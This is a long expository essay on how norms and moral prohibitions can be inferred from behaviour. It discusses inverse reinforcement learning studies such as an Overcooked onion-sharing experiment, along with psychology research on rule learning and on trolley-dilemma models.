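The motorway methods produce a map of costs, which can be hard to interpret. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) aimed to produce explicit rules by combining inverse reinforcement learning with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. They report that their method found a compact set of rules in a traffic simulator and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. A learning agent given these rules in advance trained faster and did not violate them.

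Baert and colleagues say in their abstract that the method extracts rules from "observed human trajectories", but not whether people or programs produced the demonstrations in these two tests. The results are therefore uncertain evidence about human behaviour.

The Tower of Hanoi has a rule that is easy to infer from how people play. Players may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With five discs, the shortest legal solution takes 31 moves, but a player who ignored the size rule could finish in nine. Players who follow it therefore make at least 22 extra moves in every such game. But the rule is purely a convention of the game, and it isn't wrong to stack the discs differently when tidying up.

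### Sharing onions

The study that comes closest to morality is *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 adults in the United States chose between helping themselves and helping someone else. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic, because earlier research had found Latino cultures to be more collectivist. They tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could detect such a difference from behaviour alone.

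The participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup they deliver within 60 seconds. Each soup needs three onions. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much farther. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time they could spend making another soup.

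In the first round each participant played on the left. Participants did not know that the other chef was a computer program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. In the second round the participants moved to the harder side, where half played with a program that gave them onions and half with one that never did. Those who received help roughly doubled their sharing in the third round, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

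Oliveira and colleagues trained their algorithm on the first round. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in the pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them, about one in six, the onion went to the other chef. They also removed every moment when the participant stood still. This made the data tidier but discarded any hesitation, which might have shown that someone was torn between the two options.

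The algorithm learned a separate reward function for each group from 18 numbers describing the state of the game. These included the chef's position, whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other chef had one. Oliveira and colleagues chose these features by hand, and the algorithm could learn to value the other chef's onions because they had included a feature for those onions. For comparison, they trained two more models, one only on the sequences that ended in sharing and the other only on those that didn't.

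They measured each model's altruism by a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step while sharing an onion / average reward per step while cooking with it.

The model of the Latino participants had a higher ratio than the model of the White participants, and both ratios fell between those of the two comparison models. The algorithm had therefore detected the difference in the players' behaviour.

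It is less certain that the difference is cultural. Men shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues found that this gender difference was twice as large as the difference between the two cultural groups. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants but only 52 per cent of the Latino ones. The difference between the groups remained when Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics, but they trained the algorithm on each group without adjusting for these factors. The apparent cultural value it learned may partly reflect the proportion of men in each group.

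Oliveira and colleagues then tested whether the learned values carried over to new situations. They first rearranged the kitchen in six ways, making sharing quicker than cooking in some layouts and slower in others. Without further training, the model of the Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in every layout.

The harder test was a different game, in which an agent with a good income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. Both have to pay small, unpredictable expenses. Oliveira and colleagues matched the features of the two games by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". The models carried these values into the new game:

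| Model trained on | Value of the other agent having the resource | Value of having it oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences without sharing | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sequences with sharing | 1 | 1 |

The agent with the Latino participants' values donated more often than the one with the White participants' values. But no human participants played the donation game, so we don't know whether the two groups would differ in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, but caution that in earlier research, Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

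### A trade-off and not a prohibition

The values in the table describe how much one person's gain counts relative to another's. Suppose the agent with the Latino participants' values has one unit of money left and the other agent has none. Oliveira and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. If we ignore expenses and later steps, keeping the unit is worth 1 and giving it away is worth 0.27 − 1 = −0.73, so the agent keeps it. If it has five units, it can give one away and still have the resource, so the gift doesn't reduce its own reward at that step and adds 0.27. The agents in the study behaved similarly, tending to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

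By contrast, someone who thought it morally prohibited to ignore a call for help would pass onions across the bridge even if it meant delivering no soup. Some participants may have felt this way, but a single reward function for the whole group cannot show it. The Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so individuals differed widely. A value of 0.27 could describe a group in which everyone is slightly generous or one in which a few people always help and the rest never do.

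The game also gave the participants no opportunity to do anything seriously wrong. Each chef had to stay in one half of the kitchen, so neither could steal from the other's stove. Sharing an onion is kind, but most people would not forbid keeping one. The participants received the same payment however many soups they delivered, so the stakes were low. Sharing also doubled after one minute of help, which suggests that much of it was a response to how others behaved. People do not usually treat a rule against stealing or killing that way.

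### Why the norms are mild

These studies deal with an obstacle, speeds, distances between cars, the rules of a puzzle and small acts of generosity, and none of them infers a grave moral prohibition. People constantly have a reason to cross such limits, as with theft in the shop, so a short recording contains many informative choices. Film of a motorway would rarely show a driver with a reason to run somebody over, so it would contain little evidence of that prohibition.

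People often break mild norms, which also helps, because an algorithm can measure the strength of a preference only if people sometimes choose each option. In the onion game, participants kept 2,482 onions and shared 476, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. If we treat each onion as a simple choice in the model of imperfect goal-seekers with β = 1, keeping it was worth ln 5.2, or about 1.65, more than sharing it. A much larger or smaller difference would fit the data badly.

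If nobody ever breaks a norm, we can hardly tell from the record whether it is an absolute rule or just carries a large penalty, as in the example of Ruth and Peter buying honey. The easiest norms to measure are therefore those that people weigh against other considerations, which are the least like moral prohibitions.

Oliveira and colleagues believe that their approach could in principle learn more abstract moral codes, given more training on a wider range of behaviour. They recognise that a machine could also learn a community's prejudices along with its generosity, so they suggest filtering what the machine learns from and what it does, to block behaviour that is discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the principles of the surrounding society. These filters are prohibitions that the machine would not have to infer from what people do.

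## Experiments on how people learn prohibitions

Almost every adult would say that poisoning a reservoir is wrong, though hardly anyone has seen a person do it, or seen someone with the means and a motive decide against it. Either people learn such prohibitions from something more informative than ordinary conduct, or they are born with part of the knowledge. To study this, psychologists have invented small worlds with unfamiliar rules. They show participants a few examples of somebody breaking a rule, say that each one is against the rule, and ask what else the rule forbids. Film of 500 honest shoppers contains no such labelled examples, because none of the shoppers breaks a rule and nobody comments on what they do.

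Much of this work comes from the philosopher Shaun Nichols and his collaborators. In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols argues that people acquire important features of their moral rules through general-purpose statistical learning.

### The size principle

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the main statistical idea with a game played over the telephone. A friend who owns dice with 6 to 10 sides picks one at random, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of her dice could have produced these rolls, but a ten-sided one would probably have produced a higher number by then. Each number rolled has a probability of 1/6 with the six-sided die and 1/10 with the ten-sided one, so the 12 rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1, but over a seven-sided one by only about 6 to 1.

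The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a narrow rule forbids *s* things, while a wider one forbids those and others, *S* in all. If someone draws *n* examples at random from everything the true rule forbids, and all of them fall within the narrow rule, they favour it by a ratio of

(*S*/*s*)ⁿ.

Researchers had already used this idea, called the size principle, to explain how children learn words. A child who hears a new word applied to three dalmatians will suspect that it means "dalmatian", because three dogs picked at random would seldom all be dalmatians.

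The principle can mislead a learner if the examples aren't random. Suppose a parent scolds a child four times for taking sweets from a shop without paying. The rule might cover only sweets, or it might cover all goods. If sweets make up a tenth of the goods, the formula favours the narrow rule by 10,000 to 1, and the child should conclude that she may take a comic. But the examples all involve sweets because she wanted sweets. If the parent comments on whatever she does, the scoldings are equally probable under both rules, so she can't infer from them whether she may take a comic.

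Scobee and Sastry's calculation is closely related. A constraint that removes 2 per cent of expected behaviour shrinks the permitted set to 98 per cent, so 500 honest visits favour the smaller set by a factor of (1/0.98)⁵⁰⁰, or about 24,000, the same figure calculated for theft. Examples of permitted conduct therefore favour the smallest set of permitted acts, and an algorithm that learns from them tends to forbid too much. Someone who learns from violations is more likely to forbid too little, because those examples favour the smallest set of forbidden acts.

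### Doing and allowing

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues used the size principle to explain fine distinctions in people's moral rules, such as the distinction between doing and allowing. An act-based rule against stealing, like Ruth's, covers less than a rule that also forbids letting others steal. A child who hears only about people who stole should therefore favour the act-based rule, even though those people broke both rules.

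In the experiments described in *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants saw examples in which someone broke a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to similar acts with similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent the outcome, unless the examples had included such failures.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single violation. The size principle alone can't easily explain such a quick inference. If there are as many ways to allow an outcome as to produce it, one example favours the act-based rule over a rule against both by only 2 to 1. Either participants thought the wider rule covered far more cases, or they expected an act-based rule before they saw any example.

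Ayars and Nichols think people do have this expectation and that they learn it. They call it an overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a belief about what a whole class of things tends to be like. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will guess the colour of a new bag from the first marble. Similarly, someone who has learned many act-based rules will assume after one example that a new rule is act-based too.

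To test this, Ayars and Nichols first taught participants either three act-based rules or three rules that also prohibited allowing an outcome. Everyone then learned a new rule. Participants who had learned the wider rules were more likely to think the new one also prohibited allowing the outcome. In a second study, learning three wider rules had more effect than learning one. A third study used strict liability laws, which people can break by accident. Participants who had seen such laws were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

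These studies show that a few examples can change what adults expect of a new rule. They don't show that children acquire the expectation this way, because people could also revise an innate one. The results for strict liability may apply to morality less well than the other results, because separate experiments have found that people consider strict liability laws more arbitrary than laws that require a guilty intention.

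Children can learn to expect act-based rules if most rules are act-based, but this does not explain why most rules are like that. May reports Nichols's answer that act-based rules serve human purposes better, partly because they are easier to follow and enforce. May also points out that people often wrong each other by omission, for instance by leaving debts unpaid or failing to apologise. A theory of moral learning also has to explain these wider rules, which cover omissions.

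*Learning social rules* makes the more basic objection that learning no more than the examples support is sensible when a rule is arbitrary, but moral rules should have a purpose. Someone who asks what a rule is for may find that it would serve its purpose better if it covered omissions too. This doesn't count against the experiments as an account of what people learn, but it does suggest that a child who learns rules perfectly from examples may still have no idea what they are for. In the case with the alarm, she would pay for her honey, as Ruth and Peter do, whether or not she could say what is bad about theft.

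### Whom a rule applies to

People also have to work out whose conduct a rule covers. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. One explanation for such limits is that people are prone to tribal thinking and assume from the start that norms apply only within a group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, argue that the size principle could produce the same limits without any tribal bias.

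Researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually divided between two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. A video highlighted four members of one group wearing, for example, a ribbon, with the words "This is against the rule" for each. Participants then judged whether a member of the other group who wore a ribbon was also breaking the rule. The size principle predicts that participants will confine the rule to the first group more often when that group is small, because four random offenders would seldom all come from a small minority if the rule applied to everyone.

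| First group's share of the island | Ratio in favour of a rule for that group only | Share predicted to extend the rule to the other group | Share of adults who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | Under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers changed in the predicted direction but by much less than predicted. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a bias towards rules that apply to everyone. People may have such a bias, but a bias of one fixed strength can't account for all three results. If we read the shares as degrees of confidence, the adults must have initially favoured a universal rule by about 240 to 1 when the first group was small, but by only about 2 to 1 when it was large. An unbiased learner who counted the four violations as one example would extend the rule 17, 33 and 44 per cent of the time, which is much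 closer to what the adults did. The adults may have recognised that an experimenter who picks out four Glerks in a row is not choosing offenders at random.

The psychologist Ansgar Endress had already disputed the size principle in research on how people learn abstract patterns, arguing that they do not always prefer the more specific of two rules. His evidence is another reason to doubt that the principle is a general law of human learning, though it doesn't concern moral rules.

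Partington and colleagues repeated the study with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule only to the first group in 33 per cent of scorable trials when that group was a minority and 18 per cent when it was a majority. Most five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, even a visitor from elsewhere, whatever the size of the group. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children begin with a tribal bias, at least for rules about ribbons and hats.

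The island experiment also shows that a label can teach people a prohibition that behaviour does not reveal. About 35 per cent of each group wore the ribbon, so a constraint-learning algorithm watching the islanders would have classed ribbons as permitted. The participants learned that ribbons were forbidden because a voice told them so four times.

### Acts that nobody has mentioned

No set of lessons covers every act, so learners need some way to classify the acts left out. They could assume that whatever is not expressly forbidden is permitted, which philosophers call natural liberty, or that whatever is not expressly permitted is forbidden, which is called residual prohibition.

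Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, found that people who learn prohibitions tend to infer natural liberty, while those who learn permissions tend to infer residual prohibition. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, obtained the same result with 80 American adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where the mice had a rule book containing only two rules. Half the participants read rules that allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read rules that forbade mice to visit those barns. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.9 after the permissions and 5.7 after the prohibitions.

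*Closure*, a chapter of *Rational Rules*, explains this by pedagogical sampling, the idea that a teacher chooses examples to be helpful. A helpful teacher would name the two forbidden barns if mice may go everywhere else, but the two permitted barns if they may go nowhere else. Learners who assume their teacher knows the rules and wants to be informative can therefore learn something about the green barn even though nobody has mentioned it.

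Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 of a planned 120 children aged four to six. After hearing that two barns were forbidden, 25 of 35 children thought the green one was allowed. After hearing that two were allowed, 23 of 34 thought the green one was not allowed, a result just short of statistical significance. The children differed from adults when the rules said that mice *had to* visit the red and yellow barns. Adults tended to think that a mouse who had done so was free to visit the green barn, but 23 of 33 children thought it was not. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may confuse what people ought to do with what they can do, or may be stricter about norms.

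This research helps explain why people who watch shoppers don't conclude that crawling is forbidden. Ordinary shoppers aren't trying to teach anyone the rules, so the absence of an action from their behaviour is weak evidence that it is forbidden. An algorithm that forbids everything it hasn't observed treats their behaviour as a complete list of what is permitted.

Natural liberty would be dangerous if people applied it to every unmentioned act, because parents rarely mention some harmful acts, such as poisoning a reservoir. In the earlier experiments that Stegall and colleagues replicated, people were less willing to assume that an unmentioned act was permitted if it might cause harm. They seem to bring general knowledge about harm to the lesson, since they couldn't have learned it from the two rules about barns.

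### What caregivers forbid

Toddlers do many things that adults almost never do. The psychologist Audun Dahl studied children in their second year and found that most of them sometimes hit, kicked or bit people who had not provoked them. Adults who live with a two-year-old therefore have opportunities to forbid this behaviour. By the time people are old enough to shop alone, they have often heard that hitting is wrong and rarely do it where a camera could record it, so film of adult shoppers contains almost no evidence about assault.

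Partington and colleagues cite research by Jennifer Wright and Karen Bartsch, who analysed recorded conversations and found that young children seldom hear moral rules stated explicitly. When parents do give moral instruction, they usually say "no!" or "don't!" A child who hits another and hears "don't!" can learn from that word alone that something was wrong, but not whether the rule concerns hitting, hitting siblings or making people cry.

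Explanations can narrow this down. The psychologist Judith Smetana observed young children with their caregivers and found that adults tended to point out the harm when a child hurt someone, but were more likely to mention the rule or the mess when a child broke a convention. "Don't hit her, it hurts" gives the child a reason that applies beyond hitting. A child who learns that hurting people is wrong can work out that poisoning them is wrong without seeing an example.

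Parents do sometimes state general rules. *Learning the rules of rules in disputes in family interaction* (2026) examines how they invoke a rule such as "We need to share" when a child has not done what they were told. These rules sound universal, though children find out that they do not always hold. Saying "we need to" turns one parent's request into a rule for everyone, which the parent's own conduct could hardly do. In an experiment with a pretend tea party, children saw someone make the same choice of plate but heard it explained as either a norm or a preference. They were more likely to copy her if she said that "we always use this kind" than if she said that she felt like using it today.

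### The poverty of the stimulus

The legal scholar John Mikhail doubts that children hear enough to learn the morality they end up with. His argument resembles the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky argued that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because they master rules that nobody has taught them and that they could not have worked out from the sentences they hear. Moral nativists hold the corresponding view of morality, while empiricists think that moral rules are learned.

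Mikhail's main example is the doctrine of double effect, under which harm used as a means to a good end is worse than equal harm that is only a side effect. People in many cultures judge artificial dilemmas roughly in line with the doctrine. To do so, they must distinguish ends, means and side effects, and recognise that some acts, such as battery, are wrong unless something justifies them. Few parents explain this to their children. Mikhail concludes that people have an innate moral faculty.

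As May describes it, Nichols replies that children have more evidence than nativists think. A child who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the tears, while a child who sets off the fire alarm knowing that this will make a classmate cry only foresees them. A rule against intentional harm covers less than a rule against all foreseen harm. If nearly all the violations that children hear about are intentional, the size principle favours the narrower rule, and children need no innate doctrine to learn it.

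The facts both sides are trying to explain may also be less clear than they look. Pooled results from more than 24,000 participants show that people judge harm used as a means more severely than harm caused as a side effect, but the size of the difference depends mainly on whether the harm involves personal contact, usually with physical force. A learner who merely disliked pushing people especially strongly would reproduce part of the pattern.

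Mikhail has three objections to the statistical account. First, it assumes that the learner already has concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong. Second, it shows how a child could in principle learn certain rules, but nativists claim only that children are unlikely to have learned them that way. Third, the rules in the experiments are too simple compared with people's moral knowledge, which includes prohibitions of murder and fraud, excuses such as duress and honest mistake, justifications such as self-defence, and duties to rescue others and to avoid unreasonable risks.

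Self-defence is a good test of the last objection. An empiricist could say that adults seldom scold a child for hitting back at a bully, so the size principle should favour a rule against unprovoked hitting over a rule against all hitting. This explanation requires the child to already regard provocation as something that could matter to a rule. Adults may never have scolded her for hitting someone on a boat either, but she doesn't conclude that hitting is allowed on boats. The size principle can only choose between the rules she considers, so much of the dispute is about how she comes to consider those rules. Statistical learning from a few labels doesn't supply them, which is why Mikhail's point about concepts is hard to answer.

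Empiricists can hold that the list comes from more than labels. May thinks children also learn from the consequences of their actions and from some deliberation. For example, they find out that people rarely punish white lies and that being told one often doesn't hurt much. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2022) questions the prevailing evolutionary account of the mental processes behind norms and proposes an alternative, so Mikhail's and Nichols's theories are not the only options.

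May also doubts that learning from testimony can explain moral change. Americans of many ages and religions became more accepting of gay people within a few decades, and few did so because an authority corrected their rules. May thinks many found it inconsistent to respect a gay daughter's relationship while condemning other gay relationships. People learn their society's prohibitions from labelled violations, and those prohibitions can be mistaken.

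### Moral rules and conventions

A child may hear the same "don't!" for hitting someone as for chewing gum in class. Yet by the age of three or four, children typically treat hitting as a moral offence by Turiel's test, because they say it would be wrong even if the local rules or an adult allowed it. They often explain that hitting hurts, which suggests that they have learned or worked out more than a list of forbidden acts.

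Critics reply that the evidence comes almost entirely from offences children might commit in a playground. When researchers asked people online about a wider range of harmful acts, including whipping sailors in past centuries, the usual pattern did not appear. Some people thought a harmful act could be acceptable at another time or if someone in authority approved it. Turiel's questions may therefore identify a typical feature of familiar moral rules without defining morality.

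Feelings also affect people's answers. In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols argues that distinguishing moral from conventional rules takes both knowledge of which acts are prohibited and an emotional response to them. He found that people treated disgusting breaches of etiquette much as they treated moral offences. This makes it harder to tell a moral prohibition from disgust, even when researchers can question people as well as observe their behaviour.

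Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report experiments in which people used consensus about a moral claim as evidence that it was true everywhere. Nichols, according to May, compares this to a child in Australia who thinks that July is a winter month until she hears people in films call it a summer month. She can conclude that both views are right, each for its own hemisphere. Similarly, if everyone she meets condemns stealing but people disagree about marrying cousins, she may decide that only the rule against stealing is universal. She needs to hear people's judgements to learn this, because a society that objects to marrying cousins and one that doesn't will look the same if nobody in either marries a cousin.

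### Learning from conduct alone

People infer norms from behaviour that nobody has labelled. Marco Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2016 that three-year-olds may take an adult's single deliberate act to be the correct way of doing something, even when the adult has given no sign that a rule exists. The children even objected when someone else did it differently. This inference is careless, because one person's way of handling an object is very weak evidence that other ways are forbidden.

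Partington and colleagues describe experiments by Steven Roberts and others in which children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children aged 3 to 12 said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries, and the younger ones were especially likely to say so. Nobody had told them about a rule, but they had heard a general statement about each group, which may suggest a norm more strongly than watching a few Glerks eat purple berries would.

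Children can also consider what they would expect to see by chance. Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman had three- and four-year-olds watch someone take blue flowers from a box that contained mostly red circles. Because a random choice would seldom produce only flowers, the children concluded that the person liked the flowers. Their statistical reasoning was sound, but they inferred a preference rather than a rule, and someone who avoided the red circles because they were forbidden would have made the same choices.

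Adults reason in a similar way about things that don't happen. In 2017, Anne Hsu and colleagues reported two experiments on whether people treat an absence as a coincidence or as a sign that something never occurs. Participants gave an absence more weight when the event had been more likely, roughly as a Bayesian model predicts and as constraint inference requires. The experiments show that people can do the statistical part of constraint inference. Because they concerned patterns in data, they don't show whether anyone learns a moral prohibition by noticing that others pass up something tempting.

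People's moral judgements respond to how common an act is. In nine experiments published in 2018, Björn Lindström and colleagues varied how often participants saw others behave generously or selfishly. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common. A person who relied on how common an act was would learn to leave other people's handbags alone in a town where everyone did so, but might come to think that eating together was wrong in a town with segregated dining rooms.

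## Experiments on why people refuse forbidden acts

We can know how people learn a prohibition without knowing why they obey it. Ordinary conduct rarely distinguishes people like Ruth, Peter and Hanna, so psychologists make up cases that might. They describe a situation in which a forbidden act would do some good, ask people whether the act is acceptable, and then change a detail to see whether the answers change.

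### What the trolley dilemma mixes together

In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push somebody off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists usually describe accepting the act as a utilitarian judgement, after the form of consequentialism under which people should maximise everyone's well-being. They describe refusing as a deontological judgement, because it follows the rule against killing.

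Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, argue that a single answer to a trolley dilemma cannot show whether a person's judgment is deontological or utilitarian. A woman who refuses to push someone in front of the trolley may be obeying a rule against killing, but she may also care little how many people die, or prefer to do nothing in any situation. A man who would divert the trolley looks utilitarian in the standard dilemma, but if he would also divert it to save only one life, he is not counting lives. The standard dilemma can't separate these explanations because the norm always forbids acting and acting always saves more people.

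In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) introduced the CNI model, which separates the effects of consequences, norms and a general preference for inaction on people's responses to moral dilemmas. They wrote four versions of each dilemma. A norm forbids the act in two versions and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

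One dilemma concerns a police officer who could torture a suspect. Depending on the version, the suspect may have kidnapped children or only stolen paintings. In the versions where a norm requires action, the officer's partner is torturing the suspect, and the officer can stop it by reporting him. Another dilemma concerns a surgeon who could kill a patient and give his organs to other people or, in other versions, could stop a colleague from doing so. The table shows how many of the 201 participants in the first study judged it acceptable to act.

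| Norm | Do the benefits of acting outweigh the costs? | Torture | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Yes | 66% | 26% |
| Forbids acting | No | 16% | 20% |
| Requires acting | Yes | 68% | 78% |
| Requires acting | No | 44% | 67% |

Raising the stakes increased acceptance of torture by about 49 percentage points, but acceptance of killing the patient for organs by only about 7. The comparison is rough because the stakes in the two stories differ, but the same people seem to have treated torture as something that enough good could justify, and the killing as closer to a hard constraint. An algorithm that assumed all their prohibitions were the same kind would get at least one of these wrong.

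### The processing tree

The CNI model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C*, the person answers according to the consequences. If they don't, then with probability *N* they follow the norm. If neither consequences nor the norm determines the answer, they choose inaction with probability *I* and action with probability 1 − *I*. An *I* above 0.5 means a general preference for inaction.

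If we write *a* for (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*), the chance of reaching the last branch and acting, the model predicts these rates of acceptance:

- Forbidden, benefits greater: *C* + *a*
- Forbidden, costs greater: *a*
- Required, benefits greater: *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *a*
- Required, costs greater: (1 − *C*)*N* + *a*

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives *C*, and subtracting the second from the fourth gives (1 − *C*)*N*. The standard trolley dilemma supplies only the first rate. If 46 per cent of people accept the act, *C* could be 0.46 with everyone else obeying the norm, or *C* and *N* could both be zero, with people choosing inaction 54 per cent of the time regardless of consequences or the norm.

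The model has three unknowns and is fitted to four rates, so the data can also contradict it. It predicts that changing the consequences has the same effect whether the norm forbids or requires the act. Gawronski and colleagues report that the predictions differed significantly from the data in only 2 of their 23 published studies. Those tests used averages over several dilemmas, but in the torture dilemma alone, the consequences made a difference of 49 points when the norm forbade acting and 24 when it required acting.

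In the eight studies from 2017, estimates for different groups ranged from 0.13 to 0.27 for *C*, from 0 to 0.40 for *N* and from 0.44 to 0.61 for *I*. Women had a higher *N* than men in both studies of gender (0.33 against 0.15 in the first), while *C* differed clearly only in the second. A distracting mental load raised *I* without significantly changing *C* or *N*. This suggests that the load mainly makes people less willing to act, whereas psychologists had previously thought that it made them less utilitarian because weighing consequences takes effort.

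One study compared participants with different levels of psychopathy, a personality trait that involves callousness and a lack of remorse. Those low in psychopathy had a *C* of 0.27, an *N* of 0.36 and an *I* of 0.59. Those in the highest quarter had a *C* of 0.13, an *N* of 0 and an *I* of 0.53. These estimates imply the following acceptance rates.

| Dilemma | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
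|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits greater | 46% | 54% |
| Forbidden, costs greater | 19% | 41% |
| Required, benefits greater | 72% | 54% |
| Required, costs greater | 45% | 41% |

People high in psychopathy responded less to both the norm and the consequences. As the second row shows, they were about twice as ready to accept a forbidden act even when it did more harm than good. Someone who asked only the first question, the standard kind of dilemma, would miss this and conclude that they care more about the greater good. An algorithm given only examples of people breaking a rule when doing so was beneficial could make the same mistake about their motives.

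### Which norms the participants had in mind

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, dispute the claim that a preference for inaction is separate from deontology. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and a person who followed it would often refuse to act. Ruth, who has an act-based rule against stealing, might do nothing in all four of a set of dilemmas about theft, neither stealing nor stopping other thieves. The CNI model would then give her an *I* of 1 and an *N* of 0, as if norms had no effect on her, even though she follows a strict prohibition.

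They also doubt that anyone can turn a forbidden act into a required one while keeping everything else equal. The norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm requiring someone to stop another surgeon from killing one. Stopping the other surgeon also has its own consequences, since he may retaliate, and he may know something that the person intervening does not.

Baron and Goodwin's experiments tested whether participants understood the dilemmas as intended. In half the versions, the norm and the consequences are supposed to favour the same option, yet about 30 per cent of answers to these versions in the first CNI study went against both. Baron and Goodwin gave five dilemmas to 100 people and asked them which option had the better outcome and which option a moral rule favoured.

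One dilemma from the original set concerned a hospital patient with a contagious virus. Under the researchers' classification, 26 per cent of answers went against both the norms and the consequences in one version, and 40 per cent did in another. These figures fell to 7 and 9 per cent when answers were classified by the participants' own views of both. Some participants had thought of solutions that the story didn't mention, such as quarantine. Others were careless, and people who answered quickly gave more of these puzzling answers.

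Participants also tended to deny that the rule and the consequences conflicted. In a second experiment, another 100 people considered eight cases designed so that the rule always favoured one option and the consequences the other, yet they tended to judge that both favoured the same option. They may have chosen first and then persuaded themselves that both supported their choice. If so, people's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to whether they follow a rule or weigh outcomes.

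In their reply, Gawronski and colleagues concede that a preference for inaction can be a form of deontological responding. They also found that a dilemma about paying a ransom did not work as intended, and they recommend dropping it. When they reanalysed the eight studies without it, 23 of 24 group comparisons led to the same conclusion. But they reject the demand that participants recognise the norms, because the model describes how answers change when the situation changes, and people can respond as if they agreed with a norm without thinking about it.

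This defence preserves the model but makes it harder to use as evidence for the deontological reading. A high *N* shows that people treat acts that cause harm differently from acts that prevent it. The cause could be a belief that harming people is forbidden, a feeling of revulsion or, as Gawronski and colleagues write, "something entirely different". Baron and Goodwin (2021) responded that the differences between groups may also come from how people interpret ambiguous stories. If so, the results for psychopathy might partly reflect a different reading of the dilemmas.

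### Aversion to the act itself

Older experiments, several of which Baron and Goodwin describe, avoid some of these problems by keeping the same choice between acting and not acting but changing how the harm comes about. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many children as the disease it prevented. Opposition fell sharply when the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. In both cases the number of deaths was the same and vaccinating was an action, so neither concern for the total nor a simple preference for inaction explains the change.

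In another experiment, a missile is heading for a large airliner. A commander can do nothing, put a small plane in the missile's path, or tell the airliner to turn so that the missile hits a small plane behind it. People preferred turning the airliner to using the small plane as a shield. On average, they strongly preferred doing nothing to using the shield, but had only a weak preference between doing nothing and turning the airliner. They seem to dislike causing a death directly more than anything else.

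The body may react to such acts even when they are harmless. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues had participants pretend to cause harm, for example by firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels still constricted, a sign of stress. The reaction was stronger than when they watched someone else pretend to cause harm or performed actions that took as much physical effort but didn't simulate harm. People who reacted more strongly were also less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma.

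People may refuse to harm others partly because they are averse to the action itself, apart from any sympathy for a victim. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to measure the two separately. They asked people how much it would upset them to see someone suffer, for example by falling downstairs, and how much it would upset them to do something unpleasant but harmless, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. The second measure better predicted how severely people condemned harmful acts in dilemmas.

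This kind of aversion does not fit well with either the deontological or the consequentialist reading, because the participants with the fake gun had no reason to think that firing it was forbidden or would have bad results. Their reluctance belongs in the reward function, like disgust at a half-finished sandwich. Otherwise, an algorithm will infer a rule against firing fake guns at people that applies even in a play whose script calls for it.

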